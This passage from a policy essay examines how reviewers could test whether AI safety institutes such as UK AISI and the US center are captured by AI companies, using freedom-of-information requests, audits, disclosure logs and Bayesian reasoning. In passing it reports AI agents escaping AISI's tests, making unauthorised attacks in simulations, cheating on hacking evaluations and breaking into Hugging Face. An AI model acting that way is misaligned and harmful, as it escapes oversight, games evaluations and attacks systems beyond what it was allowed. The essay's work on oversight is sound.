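The case is therefore strong evidence that an American agency withheld findings about AI companies' products, but only weak evidence that those companies had captured it. The exercise belonged to a different NIST programme from the center's, so we can learn little from it about the center's own work. The case also shows that leaks can be slow, since the public didn't hear of the report for about seven months even though some 40 outside researchers knew about it. A disagreement between four AISI researchers and one company over a single paragraph might never come out.

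Official answers are easier to get, though slower to cause a scandal. In Britain, a member of Parliament can put a written question to a minister, and anyone can make a freedom of information request. The best questions are about numbers, because officials can withhold a report's contents, citing security or commercial confidence, much more easily than they can refuse to count. A reviewer might ask how many evaluations AISI finished in a year, how many led to a public report, how many reports a company saw in draft, and how many of those changed afterwards. Ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to resign, so giving a false number would be a serious risk. They can still decline to answer, or count in a way that hides the problem, for instance by treating a change of wording as a correction.

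### Findings that AISI has published against companies' interests

AISI has published findings that the companies it depends on would have preferred to keep quiet, and anyone suspicious of it has to account for them. The timing of two of them is especially significant.

On 28 September 2026, four days after the press revealed the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI, AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. On 23 October, 11 days after the government confirmed that AISI would keep its access, AISI published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack during that summer's incident. An institute afraid of offending its suppliers would have waited in both cases.

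There are reasons not to read too much into this. In September the decision about access was Washington's, so AISI may have risked little by annoying OpenAI. The October investigation also concerned AISI's own failure, because the agents had escaped from its tests. An explanation that focuses on the model's behaviour takes some of the blame off AISI. However, three weeks earlier AISI had published an account of its security changes that acknowledged unfinished work.

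Other unwelcome findings concern the industry as a whole. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and in February that it had developed a way past the best-defended systems. The finding that open models were catching up with closed ones was bad news for every company selling access to a closed model. These results don't embarrass any particular company, so they are easier for AISI to publish than a report that names one in its title. A reviewer should give more weight to the reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, which named the model and described bad behaviour.

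All of this shows that AISI can publish findings that hurt a company, but not that it always does. A captured institute might also protect its reputation by publishing some criticism, especially of flaws the company had already fixed. But it would be unlikely to publish that criticism in the weeks when its access was least secure.

### What AISI keeps private

Much of AISI's work never reaches the public, and Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that a lot of its influence on policy happens behind the scenes. AISI is right to withhold more than recipes for weapons. A method that defeats one company's filters may work on another's, and naming the model with the weakest safeguards would show attackers where to start.

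The US government is moving toward more classified testing. Under an executive order of June 2026, it is to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter. The center's newer agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings. An outside reviewer will therefore probably learn less about American tests, whatever the companies want.

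However, institutes sometimes withhold more than is needed to keep dangerous details secret. The Kimi K3 report came out four days before the company planned to let anyone download the model. It gave scores and said plainly that the model's safeguards had not prevented attempted attacks, but it contained no instructions for an attacker. An institute can usually do the same for a closed model by publishing how serious a problem is and whether the company has fixed it, without explaining how it found the problem.

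The time since a flaw was fixed also helps reviewers judge whether there is a good reason to keep it secret. Software companies and security researchers generally keep a flaw secret until there is a fix and then publish it, and in 2025 AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how far this practice suits AI safeguards. The reason for hiding a fixed flaw weakens over time, unlike the reason for hiding a weapon recipe. If AISI still won't say that a flaw existed a year after the company fixed it, and knowing about the flaw wouldn't help an attacker against other models, the most likely remaining reason is that disclosure would embarrass someone. Reviewers could ask AISI how many fixed flaws it has not disclosed, sorted by company and age.

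AISI could also make later editing detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint of each report on the day it finishes the report. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone can compute from the document, that changes if any word changes, and that reveals nothing about the contents. When AISI released the report, anyone could check that the text was the same. If AISI never released it, the public would still know that a report existed. Each section would need its own code, because removing dangerous parts before release would change the code for the whole report. A parliamentary committee could use the same codes to confirm that the draft it was reading was the one that went to the company. The codes would not reveal findings that researchers softened before writing them down.

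## Which signs can be checked without inside access?

Until an institute publishes fingerprints of its reports, a reviewer has to work with existing evidence. Some of it is on the public record, and some is available on request through a formal procedure such as a freedom of information request or a parliamentary question. The rest is inside only, known just to the institute and the company.

The table sorts ten signs by these levels. The effort column is a rough estimate for one person with no contacts at the institute.

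| Sign | Source | Level | Effort | How an institute or company could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff origin | Staff pages, papers, professional profiles | Public record | A week | Bring in company alumni as contractors or visiting fellows |
| Staff destination | Published lists of senior leavers; profiles of the rest | Public record for senior staff; totals on request | A week, plus a month's wait for totals | The leaver joins a consultancy or nonprofit that the developer funds |
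| Shares held | Declarations of interests; US disclosure reports | Public record or on request for senior people; inside only for most researchers | A day for senior people | Hold the stake through a fund |
| Models tested | Institute's website, system cards, press | Public record in part; totals on request | Three days, plus a month's wait | Supply a late or filtered version, so that the test still counts |
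| Terms of access | Testing agreements | On request | A month, or years if it goes to court | Leave the important terms unwritten |
| Core budget | Departmental accounts, acts of Congress | Public record | An hour or two | Have a company pay for something outside the budget |
| Company contributions | Announcements; the terms of each gift | Public record in part; terms on request | Two days, plus a month's wait | Give credits or free licences, or give through a charity |
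| Co-authorship | First pages of papers | Public record | Two days | List only a university post, or comment without signing |
| Publication gap | Dates of release and publication | Public record; completion dates on request | An afternoon | Put off declaring the report finished |
| Edits to drafts | Drafts, company comments, final reports | Inside only | Weeks, with an auditor's powers | Soften the finding before anyone writes it down |

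The first eight signs concern exposure. Only the publication gap and the edits to drafts concern conduct, and a long gap is weak evidence by itself. An outsider could therefore measure AISI's ties to the industry quite thoroughly in a few weeks and still know very little about whether those ties had changed any of its reports. This is the main difficulty in judging an institute from outside, and more time spent on public records doesn't remove it.

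Public records can also be out of date. DSIT's published declaration of Ian Hogarth's interests shows his term as AISI's chair ending on 9 December 2025, although he still holds the post. A reader can't tell whether he has acquired new interests since the last update.

The government also publishes notices for its larger contracts, but these get too little attention. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, for example, DSIT sought an outside firm to help with AISI's research and evaluations. A firm that helps build AISI's tests might also work for the developers whose models AISI tests, so a reviewer should check the client lists of AISI's contractors as well as the CVs of AISI's own staff.

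### Freedom of information in Britain

Anyone can ask a British public body for recorded information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the body must normally answer within 20 working days. Requests about AISI now go to the Cabinet Office, which the government's page on the AI Security Institute lists as its parent. Papers from before the move in July 2026 may still be with the department that took over DSIT's work. A requester should write to both, because either could truthfully reply that it doesn't hold the document.

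The Act has many exemptions, and five matter most here:

- Section 43 covers information that would harm someone's commercial interests, including a developer's.
- Section 41 covers information that somebody else supplied in confidence.
- Section 24 covers national security.
- Section 23 covers anything that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them.
- Section 36 covers frank advice and discussion among officials.

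Under sections 24, 36 and 43, the department must also weigh the public interest in releasing the information against the harm. Section 23 has no such test, which matters because AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ.

Section 41 protects only information that the department obtained from someone else. In 2006 the Information Tribunal decided that the negotiated terms of an agreement between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair were not information that one side had obtained from the other. By that reasoning, the government would struggle to call the whole of AISI's access agreement with OpenAI confidential, though it could black out technical details that OpenAI had supplied. AISI's own test results didn't come from the company either. The government would probably rely on section 43 instead.

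At least two requests about AISI produced information. In September 2024 someone asked for the declarations of interests of Matt Clifford, including the one for his AISI role, and Saul Klein, another DSIT appointee. Both held shares in the AI firm Faculty. DSIT's *Response: Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) came 20 working days later. The department published Clifford's declaration the same day, citing the public interest, and released the appointment letter. It withheld the value of shareholdings as personal data. The requester also asked how many potential conflicts officials had identified in Clifford's other role, as lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The department said it held no calculated total. Because a request for a number can fail in this way, a requester does better to ask for the documents from which to count.

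The second request was about how AISI had chosen the guests for a conference it was organising in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend on the event. DSIT's *Response: Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024) came a week later and disclosed part of the information. Neither request concerned AISI's findings. No request for its access agreements, its drafts or companies' comments on those drafts appears to be on the public record, so nobody can say with confidence how the government would respond to one.

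In one of the closest precedents, a requester asked DSIT about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment by Amazon Web Services, which also backs AISI's grant fund. DSIT released some of the material and withheld the rest under sections 36, 40 (personal data) and 43. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, sided with DSIT in a decision of 5 December 2025. Officials could make the same arguments about AISI's meetings with OpenAI.

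Complaining to the ICO can still be worthwhile. In another case, decided in November 2025, DSIT had used the national security exemption to withhold information about the 2024 general election. It released some of that information while the ICO was investigating.

Another weakness is how public bodies search for documents. At the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, staff usually search their own files, and the IT department does the search only when that would work better. If AISI does the same, the person who toned down a paragraph could be the one who looks for the emails about it. The bank also requires a written description of each search in case someone challenges the result, and a requester can ask for that description. Deliberately hiding or destroying a document to prevent its release is a criminal offence.

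### Freedom of information in the United States

The American Freedom of Information Act also gives agencies 20 working days to respond, though they often take much longer. Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold classified information, so it will cover more of the US center's work as its testing becomes more secret. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, agencies can generally use it to withhold information that a company customarily keeps private and that the government promised not to reveal. Exemption 5 covers drafts and internal deliberation.

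A company's comments on a draft may be easier to get than the draft itself. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that Exemption 5 did not protect letters that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department about water rights, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. A developer that objects to a finding about its model also argues for its own interests, so the center would have to rely on Exemption 4, and a complaint that a test was unfair is not obviously a trade secret.

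The center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are promising documents to seek because there are two versions. When the center announced its deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said in an emailed bulletin that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions. A reviewer who obtained both versions could see whether the companies had gained a right to comment on reports or to block them. Subscribing to these bulletins is also useful, because subscribers keep their copies even if the department deletes the web page.

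In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the terms of a related arrangement, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the White House science office, among others. It sought the framework's full text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies. It also asked for records of how the agencies had searched and an itemised list of anything they withheld, with reasons. Agencies usually produce such a list only after the requester sues. No agency appears to have published a reply, and in early November the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

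Lawsuits over records requests are common enough that a requester should plan for one. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, sued the Commerce Department in January 2024 over a request for records about AI at NIST, the center's parent agency. The complaint, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), shows how to keep a request manageable. The foundation named the officials whose files it wanted searched and limited one part of the request to documents that combined "artificial intelligence" with certain other terms, such as "White House" or the email domain of the Department of Homeland Security. A reviewer of the center could ask for messages between the officials who sign off reports and any openai.com address in the month before a particular report came out.

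Reporters have been testing what the law covers. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* describes more than 100 requests about the administration's moves on AI. In one, a New York Times journalist asked the Treasury for a named employee's chats with AI systems, including Claude and ChatGPT. If an official at the center used ChatGPT to reword a report on OpenAI, that conversation might also be a government record.

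The planned move of three of the center's senior officials to the White House could make some of this unavailable. The Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, but it does cover some White House offices, including the science office that received Protect Democracy's request, so a reviewer should find out which office the officials join. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office didn't create this problem, because the British Act covers the whole department.

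### Questions and letters from legislators

A member of Parliament can usually get a written answer from a minister within about a week, far sooner than through a freedom of information request, but a broad question tends to get a broad answer. In March 2026, Narayan's written answer to a question about AI procurement referred to the three memoranda the government had already published and added that AISI "collaborates closely" with the companies.

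Select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government departments, can call for people and papers, but civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, who can decide what to release. AISI also hasn't always been quick to cooperate. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to Henry de Zoete dated 7 September, committee chair Liam Byrne complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date in a parliamentary recess, when members would be away. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

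The delay may have been due to workload rather than evasion, since AISI was changing departments and dealing with its own security incident that summer. Committees have had more success getting answers from ministers. For example, Chi Onwurah's letter about Clifford's job at Anthropic elicited the date when officials learned of it.

In the United States, one senator can write a letter, as Ted Budd did about the center's publications, but usually only a committee majority can force an agency to hand over documents.

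### The UN panel's funders

Outsiders can sometimes get an admission without any legal power. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 expert members, reviews the evidence on AI for governments. Unlike an AI safety institute, it doesn't test models, but it faces the same question about its independence from AI companies.

The UN AI panel's rules on conflicts of interest were weak from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and that the founding document did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The panel's first report, in July 2026, named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out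 that the report gave no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture but was a good reason to publish the details.

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times reported that a UN AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

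That is a real effect for one investigation, but the admission concerns exposure, not conduct. To assess conduct, a reviewer would have to read what the panel wrote. Four days before the article, the panel had issued a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief treated the incident mainly as a fault in the model and so shifted blame away from the company. A suspicious reader could connect this with the donors, but the brief also attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", and a warning that humans may lose control of OpenAI's models does little to help the company.

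The admission did not satisfy the critics, who still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints on 6 October. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has taken money from the Omidyar Network. The July article disclosed these ties, but the panel's report had not disclosed its members' ties.

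### What only insiders know

Four kinds of evidence normally stay inside an institute: draft reports, companies' comments on them, tests that staff decided not to run for fear of losing access, and informal talk. The first two exist on paper, so an official with the right powers could read them. The other two may leave no record, for example if a manager remarks in conversation that this would be a bad month to annoy Anthropic and a researcher drops an experiment. Even a company's refusal to let AISI test a model can stay private. September's refusals became widely known through press reports, such as Kelly's for IT Pro.

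A national auditor is the outsider best placed to see the drafts. The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments for Parliament, has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs. It may not question the merits of a policy, but it could examine how AISI handles companies' comments, because that is a matter of procedure. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office has similar powers, with some exceptions, and can sue an agency that refuses to hand over documents.

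An auditor could check a random sample of evaluations instead of reading them all. If an institute had finished 40 evaluations and softened four, a sample of 10 would have a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 20 would have a 95 per cent chance. For each evaluation in the sample, the auditor would collect the raw results, the first full draft, the company's comments, the published report and whatever went to ministers. The sample would need to include evaluations that never led to a report, because a sample of published reports would miss any findings the institute withheld altogether.

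The auditor would then have to decide which changes were corrections. The auditor could give an independent specialist the raw results and both versions of a disputed passage, without saying which came first, and ask which version the results support. If the specialist usually chose the published text, the institute was probably correcting errors. If the specialist usually chose the draft, the auditor would have evidence that the institute had softened its findings, which no outsider could otherwise obtain. Counting how many changes favoured the company wouldn't work, because companies seldom point out mistakes that flatter them, so most changes after their comments would favour them even at an honest institute.

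None of this requires the auditor to publish secrets. The audit could say, for instance, that companies asked for changes to 14 of the institute's 20 reports, that the institute agreed in nine cases, and that the results did not support the change in two of those nine.

Staff who know that an auditor will read their drafts may write milder ones, so the auditor should start from the raw results. The specialist would need security clearance and no recent job at a developer, and few people with the necessary skill meet both conditions. Sampling would also miss tests that never happened, so the auditor could compare each quarter's plans with the tests that staff ran, and interview researchers in private about anything missing.

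### Disclosures that would help most

Publishing a few documents regularly would put most of the ten signs on the public record:

- **A log of evaluations.** For each model, the institute would give the dates when it received it, finished testing and published, or say that it published nothing. Models with secret names could appear after release.
- **The access agreements.** The institute would publish redacted copies, including superseded versions.
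- **Declarations of interests.** Everyone who leads evaluations or writes or approves reports would declare shares and recent employers, with shareholdings in broad bands.
- **Yearly staff totals.** The institute would say how many people joined from frontier developers and how many left for them.
- **A register of contributions.** It would cover cash, credits, free software and seconded staff, with any conditions.
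- **A yearly count of changes.** The institute would sort the changes that followed companies' comments into factual corrections, security deletions and matters of wording.

The declarations are the most intrusive item, but other scientific bodies already require similar ones. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) applies to the climate panel's leaders, the authors responsible for a report's content, the editors who oversee its review, and professional support staff, which is a sensible model for who at AISI should declare. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a committee review them, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, as Tucker and colleagues note. AISI has reason to be more cautious than a medicines agency, since a list of everyone who tests models for bioweapons risks would interest hostile governments.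 It could publish the declarations of the few people who approve reports and let an auditor check the rest.

The log should come first, because it would take almost no work. Companies have more reason to resist the count of changes. That count would be much more useful if an auditor sampled the drafts and checked how the institute had labelled each change.

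## How should a reviewer weigh the signs when other causes could produce them?

Even if an institute published all of these documents, a reviewer would still have to work out why it behaved as it did. A report may be missing because a developer didn't want it published, but also because politicians stopped it, it contained secrets, an agreement protected the company's information, nobody had time to write it, or the staff honestly came to agree with the company's objections. The US center in 2026 is a good case for comparing these explanations because all of them were plausible and a fair amount of the evidence is public.

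### What happened at the US center

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gil's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) summarises the story. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed a week earlier. The center was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyber-attacks or make biological weapons.

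The White House was already helping to run the center. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage it six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Collin Burns lost the director's post within days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department then expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but the post was still vacant in November.

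Members of both parties asked what was going on. Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the specific justification for ousting two directors, removing documents about the testing agreements and blocking reports (Khanna 2026). Part of his premise is in dispute, since a Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always temporary.

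In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A month later, the Associated Press described the staff's informal reporting to the White House.

Headlines overstated the halt. Three of the five reports on Chinese models in NIST's list of the center's work came out after the June order. The center published its last public report on an American model in December 2024, so the order can't have first stopped such reports, though it may have kept them from resuming.

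### Separating capture from its rivals

**Political control** should produce changes that suit the government even when they hurt developers, so a reviewer can look for decisions that go against what the companies said they wanted. The center's case has at least one. Gil notes that OpenAI publicly called for the center to be strengthened the week before news of the halt. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three days after news of the halt, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. A government serving developers would have been very unlikely to do that, although the controls might have pleased a rival of Anthropic.

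There are also signs of a struggle between officials. The Journal's sources said some of them believed the executive order gave a new group the work the center was already doing. The order asks the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop the classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Gil reports that the Journal saw the order as a win for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and for Cairncross.

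In September the White House also used Cairncross's office to ask developers to keep new models from AISI. The same office sent the letter refusing to give Protect Democracy key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached that month after a lawsuit. The administration had finalised the framework in August without releasing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Cairncross's office therefore had a part in three decisions to restrict testing or information about it, and the press accounts attribute all three to officials.

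If **national-security secrecy** explains what an institute withholds, it should withhold details that would help an attacker, whichever company made the model, and publish the rest. A reviewer can check this against what the institute, or an allied one with similar secrets, has published about comparable dangers. CAISI's own reports count against secrecy as a full explanation. On the 32-step network attack, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. If those scores were safe to publish, a similar score for a named American model would probably have been safe too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, though CAISI's newer agreements with developers allow classified ones.

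Khanna's letter cites press reports that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in its AI Action Plan to study these and publish as appropriate. A need for secrecy doesn't explain this, because an account of how a Chinese chatbot answers questions about Taiwan would not help a hacker. Capture by American developers doesn't explain it either, because they would welcome such findings. A change in political priorities or a shortage of staff might explain it.

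**Commercial confidentiality** covers information such as how a safety filter works or the existence of an unreleased model. The simplest way to distinguish it from capture is to ask the company whether it objects to publication. If it doesn't and the report still isn't published, confidentiality isn't the reason. If the company objects to the finding itself rather than to a technical detail, its claim of confidentiality has become a way to control the report.

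The center's reports are consistent with a limited form of confidentiality. In its GLM-5.2 assessment of 17 July, CAISI used two named American models for comparison, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which were then about seven and five months old. Six days later, its Kimi K3 report did not name the newest American models, which CAISI had tested with some safeguards disabled, a version the public can't use. CAISI seems to decide which models to name by their age, and it treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike. But confidentiality can't explain why it publishes so little about American models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found, so both companies allow some government findings to be published.

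**Lack of staff** is a likely reason the same cards list no vulnerabilities from the center. By Transformer's count, AISI has more than three times as many people. The center has about $15 million this year, more than the usual figure of $10 million, because it is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. A shortage should slow everything down gradually, and slow testing more than writing, since a one-page summary takes far less work than the evaluation behind it. But the order to stop at the center had a date, and the testing was to continue. Since then, the staff have also produced a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. A shortage may explain the missing findings on propaganda, but it doesn't explain the halt.

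The remaining explanation is **sincere agreement between experts**. The center's staff might have heard a company's case and found it convincing. To test this, a reviewer would look at how the same staff treated the same result from a company they had no reason to please. The reports on Chinese models suggest that the staff can be fair to such companies. Although the GLM-5.2 assessment criticised the model's biology safeguards, it also found that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But the comparison also needs a recent report on an American model, and there isn't one. In any case, the staff's opinions can't explain the halt, because it came from officials outside the center.

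The evidence favours political control as the cause of the halt. The officials probably did act partly out of concern for security, but that doesn't explain what the center went on publishing and what it left out. I think it's unlikely that a developer brought about the order by capturing the center.

This conclusion is weaker for the industry as a whole than for any one company. If a single developer had captured the center, only the reports on that developer would be missing. If American developers had captured it together, the reports on all of them would be missing, as the list shows. Developers could also have got their way through the White House without influencing the center. Transformer describes the decision to block Mythos and Fable as the outcome of a "war of influence" among officials, the former White House AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Companies involved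 in that dispute could also have had views on the center's reports.

A reviewer can check the quarterly lobbying reports that American companies must file, which list the agencies they contacted and the issues they raised. The filings for April to June 2026 would show whether any developer reported lobbying Cairncross's office in the weeks around the halt. They don't cover every conversation, so finding no such lobbying would be only mildly reassuring. The best evidence about the longer silence on American models would be the center's original and renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

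### What closeness to the White House could change

The critics the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News were more worried about what might happen than about what already had. They feared that politics would start to shape decisions on issues such as hacking and biological weapons, and that officials might tone down the center's findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" make policy in the public's interest.

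The fear is reasonable even though politicians, not developers, seem to be in control. In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. An administration that relies on the companies' promises has a reason to dislike a report showing that one of them broke its promise. The center could then soften a finding in a company's favour without the company asking. This wouldn't be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, since the industry didn't cause it, but the public would be just as badly informed.

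Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence. Transformer reports that the center played only a peripheral part in decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and the results had little influence on what happened. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leaders closer to where decisions are made. Officials who sit near Kratsios and Cairncross would presumably be heard more easily.

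The case about money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget. Kratsios's statement to lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources may help (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). But according to Transformer, a House spending rule currently limits the center's main funding bill to $20 million, and moving three officials across Washington doesn't change that limit.

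Both sides could be right, because the center could gain influence inside the government while the public learns less from it. A reviewer should therefore track the two separately. The center's budget and its role in decisions about particular models would show whether its influence had grown. The critics' fear that the public will learn less is harder to check. A published report on an American model that describes an unfixed flaw or a broken commitment would be evidence against it. If the center kept testing American models for years but published nothing about them, that would support the critics.

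### A worked example with invented numbers

A reviewer can extend the earlier use of Bayes' rule to several explanations at once. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the reviewer starts by assigning a 20 per cent chance that developers have captured an institute, 20 per cent that politicians control it, and 60 per cent that it is independent. For each sign, the reviewer then estimates a likelihood under each explanation, which is how probable the sign would be if that explanation were true.

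Take the sign that many staff came from AI companies, with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The reviewer multiplies each starting chance by its likelihood:

- captured: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- politically controlled: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- independent: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

These add up to 0.74. Dividing each by 0.74 gives new chances of about 22, 22 and 57 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for two more signs, starting from 20, 20 and 60 per cent each time. The figures in each cell are for capture, political control and independence, in that order.

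| Sign | Likelihoods | Chances after seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Many staff came from AI companies | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 22%, 22%, 57% |
| The government orders a halt to all reports | 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 | 12%, 71%, 18% |
| The institute withholds reports on one company only | 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 | 67%, 13%, 20% |

The staff ties barely change the probabilities, because they are common under all three explanations. The halt makes capture less likely than before. A halt for everyone is unlikely under capture because it does little for any one developer, which loses its favourable reports along with the bad ones. The gap in the reports on one company is the least noticeable of the three signs, but it is the only one that makes capture the most likely explanation.

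The results depend on the likelihoods, so the reviewer should try changing them. Perhaps an independent institute would also receive such an order fairly often in a year when models had become dangerously good at hacking. If the reviewer raises that likelihood from 0.05 to 0.2, political control and independence come out equal at 46 per cent, and capture falls to 8 per cent. Changing this one likelihood therefore removes political control's lead over independence, but capture remains unlikely.

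How the reviewer describes the sign matters even more. At the US center, the government reportedly ordered a halt, but reports on Chinese models kept coming out while none appeared on American ones. American developers as a group might well want that. If the reviewer gives this more exact description a likelihood of 0.3 under capture, 0.6 under political control and 0.05 otherwise, the chance of capture rises to 29 per cent instead of falling to 12. Political control is still the most likely explanation, at 57 per cent, but the sign now counts slightly in favour of capture.

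The third sign has a similar weakness, because governments can favour some companies over others, and the administration spent part of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic. If a politically controlled institute would withhold reports on one company 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, the chance of capture falls from 67 per cent to 53.

The reviewer can multiply the signs' likelihoods together only if the signs are independent under each explanation. That means that if the explanation were true, seeing one sign would make the others no more likely. Suppose the reviewer sees the halt and then learns that the institute's staff report informally to the president's office. If the reviewer gives the second sign the same likelihoods as the first and multiplies, the chance of political control rises from 71 to 95 per cent. But these two signs probably have a common cause, because once the president's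 office can order an institute to stop publishing, it is not very surprising that the staff report to it.

The reviewer should instead ask how likely the second sign is under each explanation, given that the first has already appeared. Suppose that probability is 0.6 under capture, 0.8 under political control and 0.6 under independence. The second sign then raises the chance of political control from 71 per cent to only about 76 per cent, so most of the earlier rise to 95 per cent came from counting one fact twice.

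The evidence about the US center contains many such repetitions. Budd's and Khanna's letters both cite the Wall Street Journal's story about the halt, so they confirm that Congress was concerned but add little evidence that the halt happened. The moves of officials to the White House and the informal reporting may be two accounts of one change. Signs of capture by developers overlap in the same way. For example, a company's former employee may arrange a research partnership that leads to three joint papers and a gift of computing credits. A careless reviewer would count these as six separate signs, though they all come from one relationship. It is safer to treat each sign separately, as the table does, and to combine only those that clearly have different causes.

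### Should reviewers use a scorecard?

Few parliamentary committees will want to argue about likelihoods, and a scorecard is much simpler. The reviewer lists signs, such as the ten in the previous section, gives an institute one point for each it shows, and publishes the total every year. The method is inexpensive, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Asking every institute the same questions makes it harder for the reviewer to go easy on a favourite, and a busy minister could see from a rising total that something needs attention.

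The total wrongly treats all signs as equal. In the invented example, staff ties raised the chance of capture by two percentage points and the one-company gap raised it by 47, but each is worth one point on a scorecard. Eight of the ten signs in the previous section concern exposure, so a high total would mostly mean that an institute had many dealings with companies. AISI would probably score worse than the US center on company money and on dependence on companies for access. Yet AISI has published unwelcome findings about American models this year, while the center has published no report on an American model, so a committee that relied on those parts of the score would trust the wrong institute more.

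Publishing the score creates another problem, known as Goodhart's law: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. When England told its hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock started later. An institute scored on prompt publication could similarly avoid declaring awkward reports finished, or split one dull report into three to raise its publication rate. It might also give up things the public needs, for instance by turning down an excellent researcher for having worked at OpenAI, or by dropping a joint study that only a developer has the computing power to run.

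Developers could game the score too. If it included the share of models that an institute tested before release, any developer could lower it by sending its next model late. An institute that cared about its score would then have a new reason to keep developers happy, so the score would create some of the pressure it was meant to detect.

These are good reasons not to publish a single total, but a reviewer can still use a checklist. The reviewer could print the answers without adding them up, with the conduct signs first and a sentence on the most likely innocent explanation for each. Scores are safest for items that an institute can improve only by doing something useful. For example, if a reviewer gives credit for publishing the date each model arrived, the obvious way to earn it is to publish the date, and a false date would be risky because the developer knows the true one. Reviewers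 could also change some of the questions each year without notice, so an institute couldn't prepare for them all.
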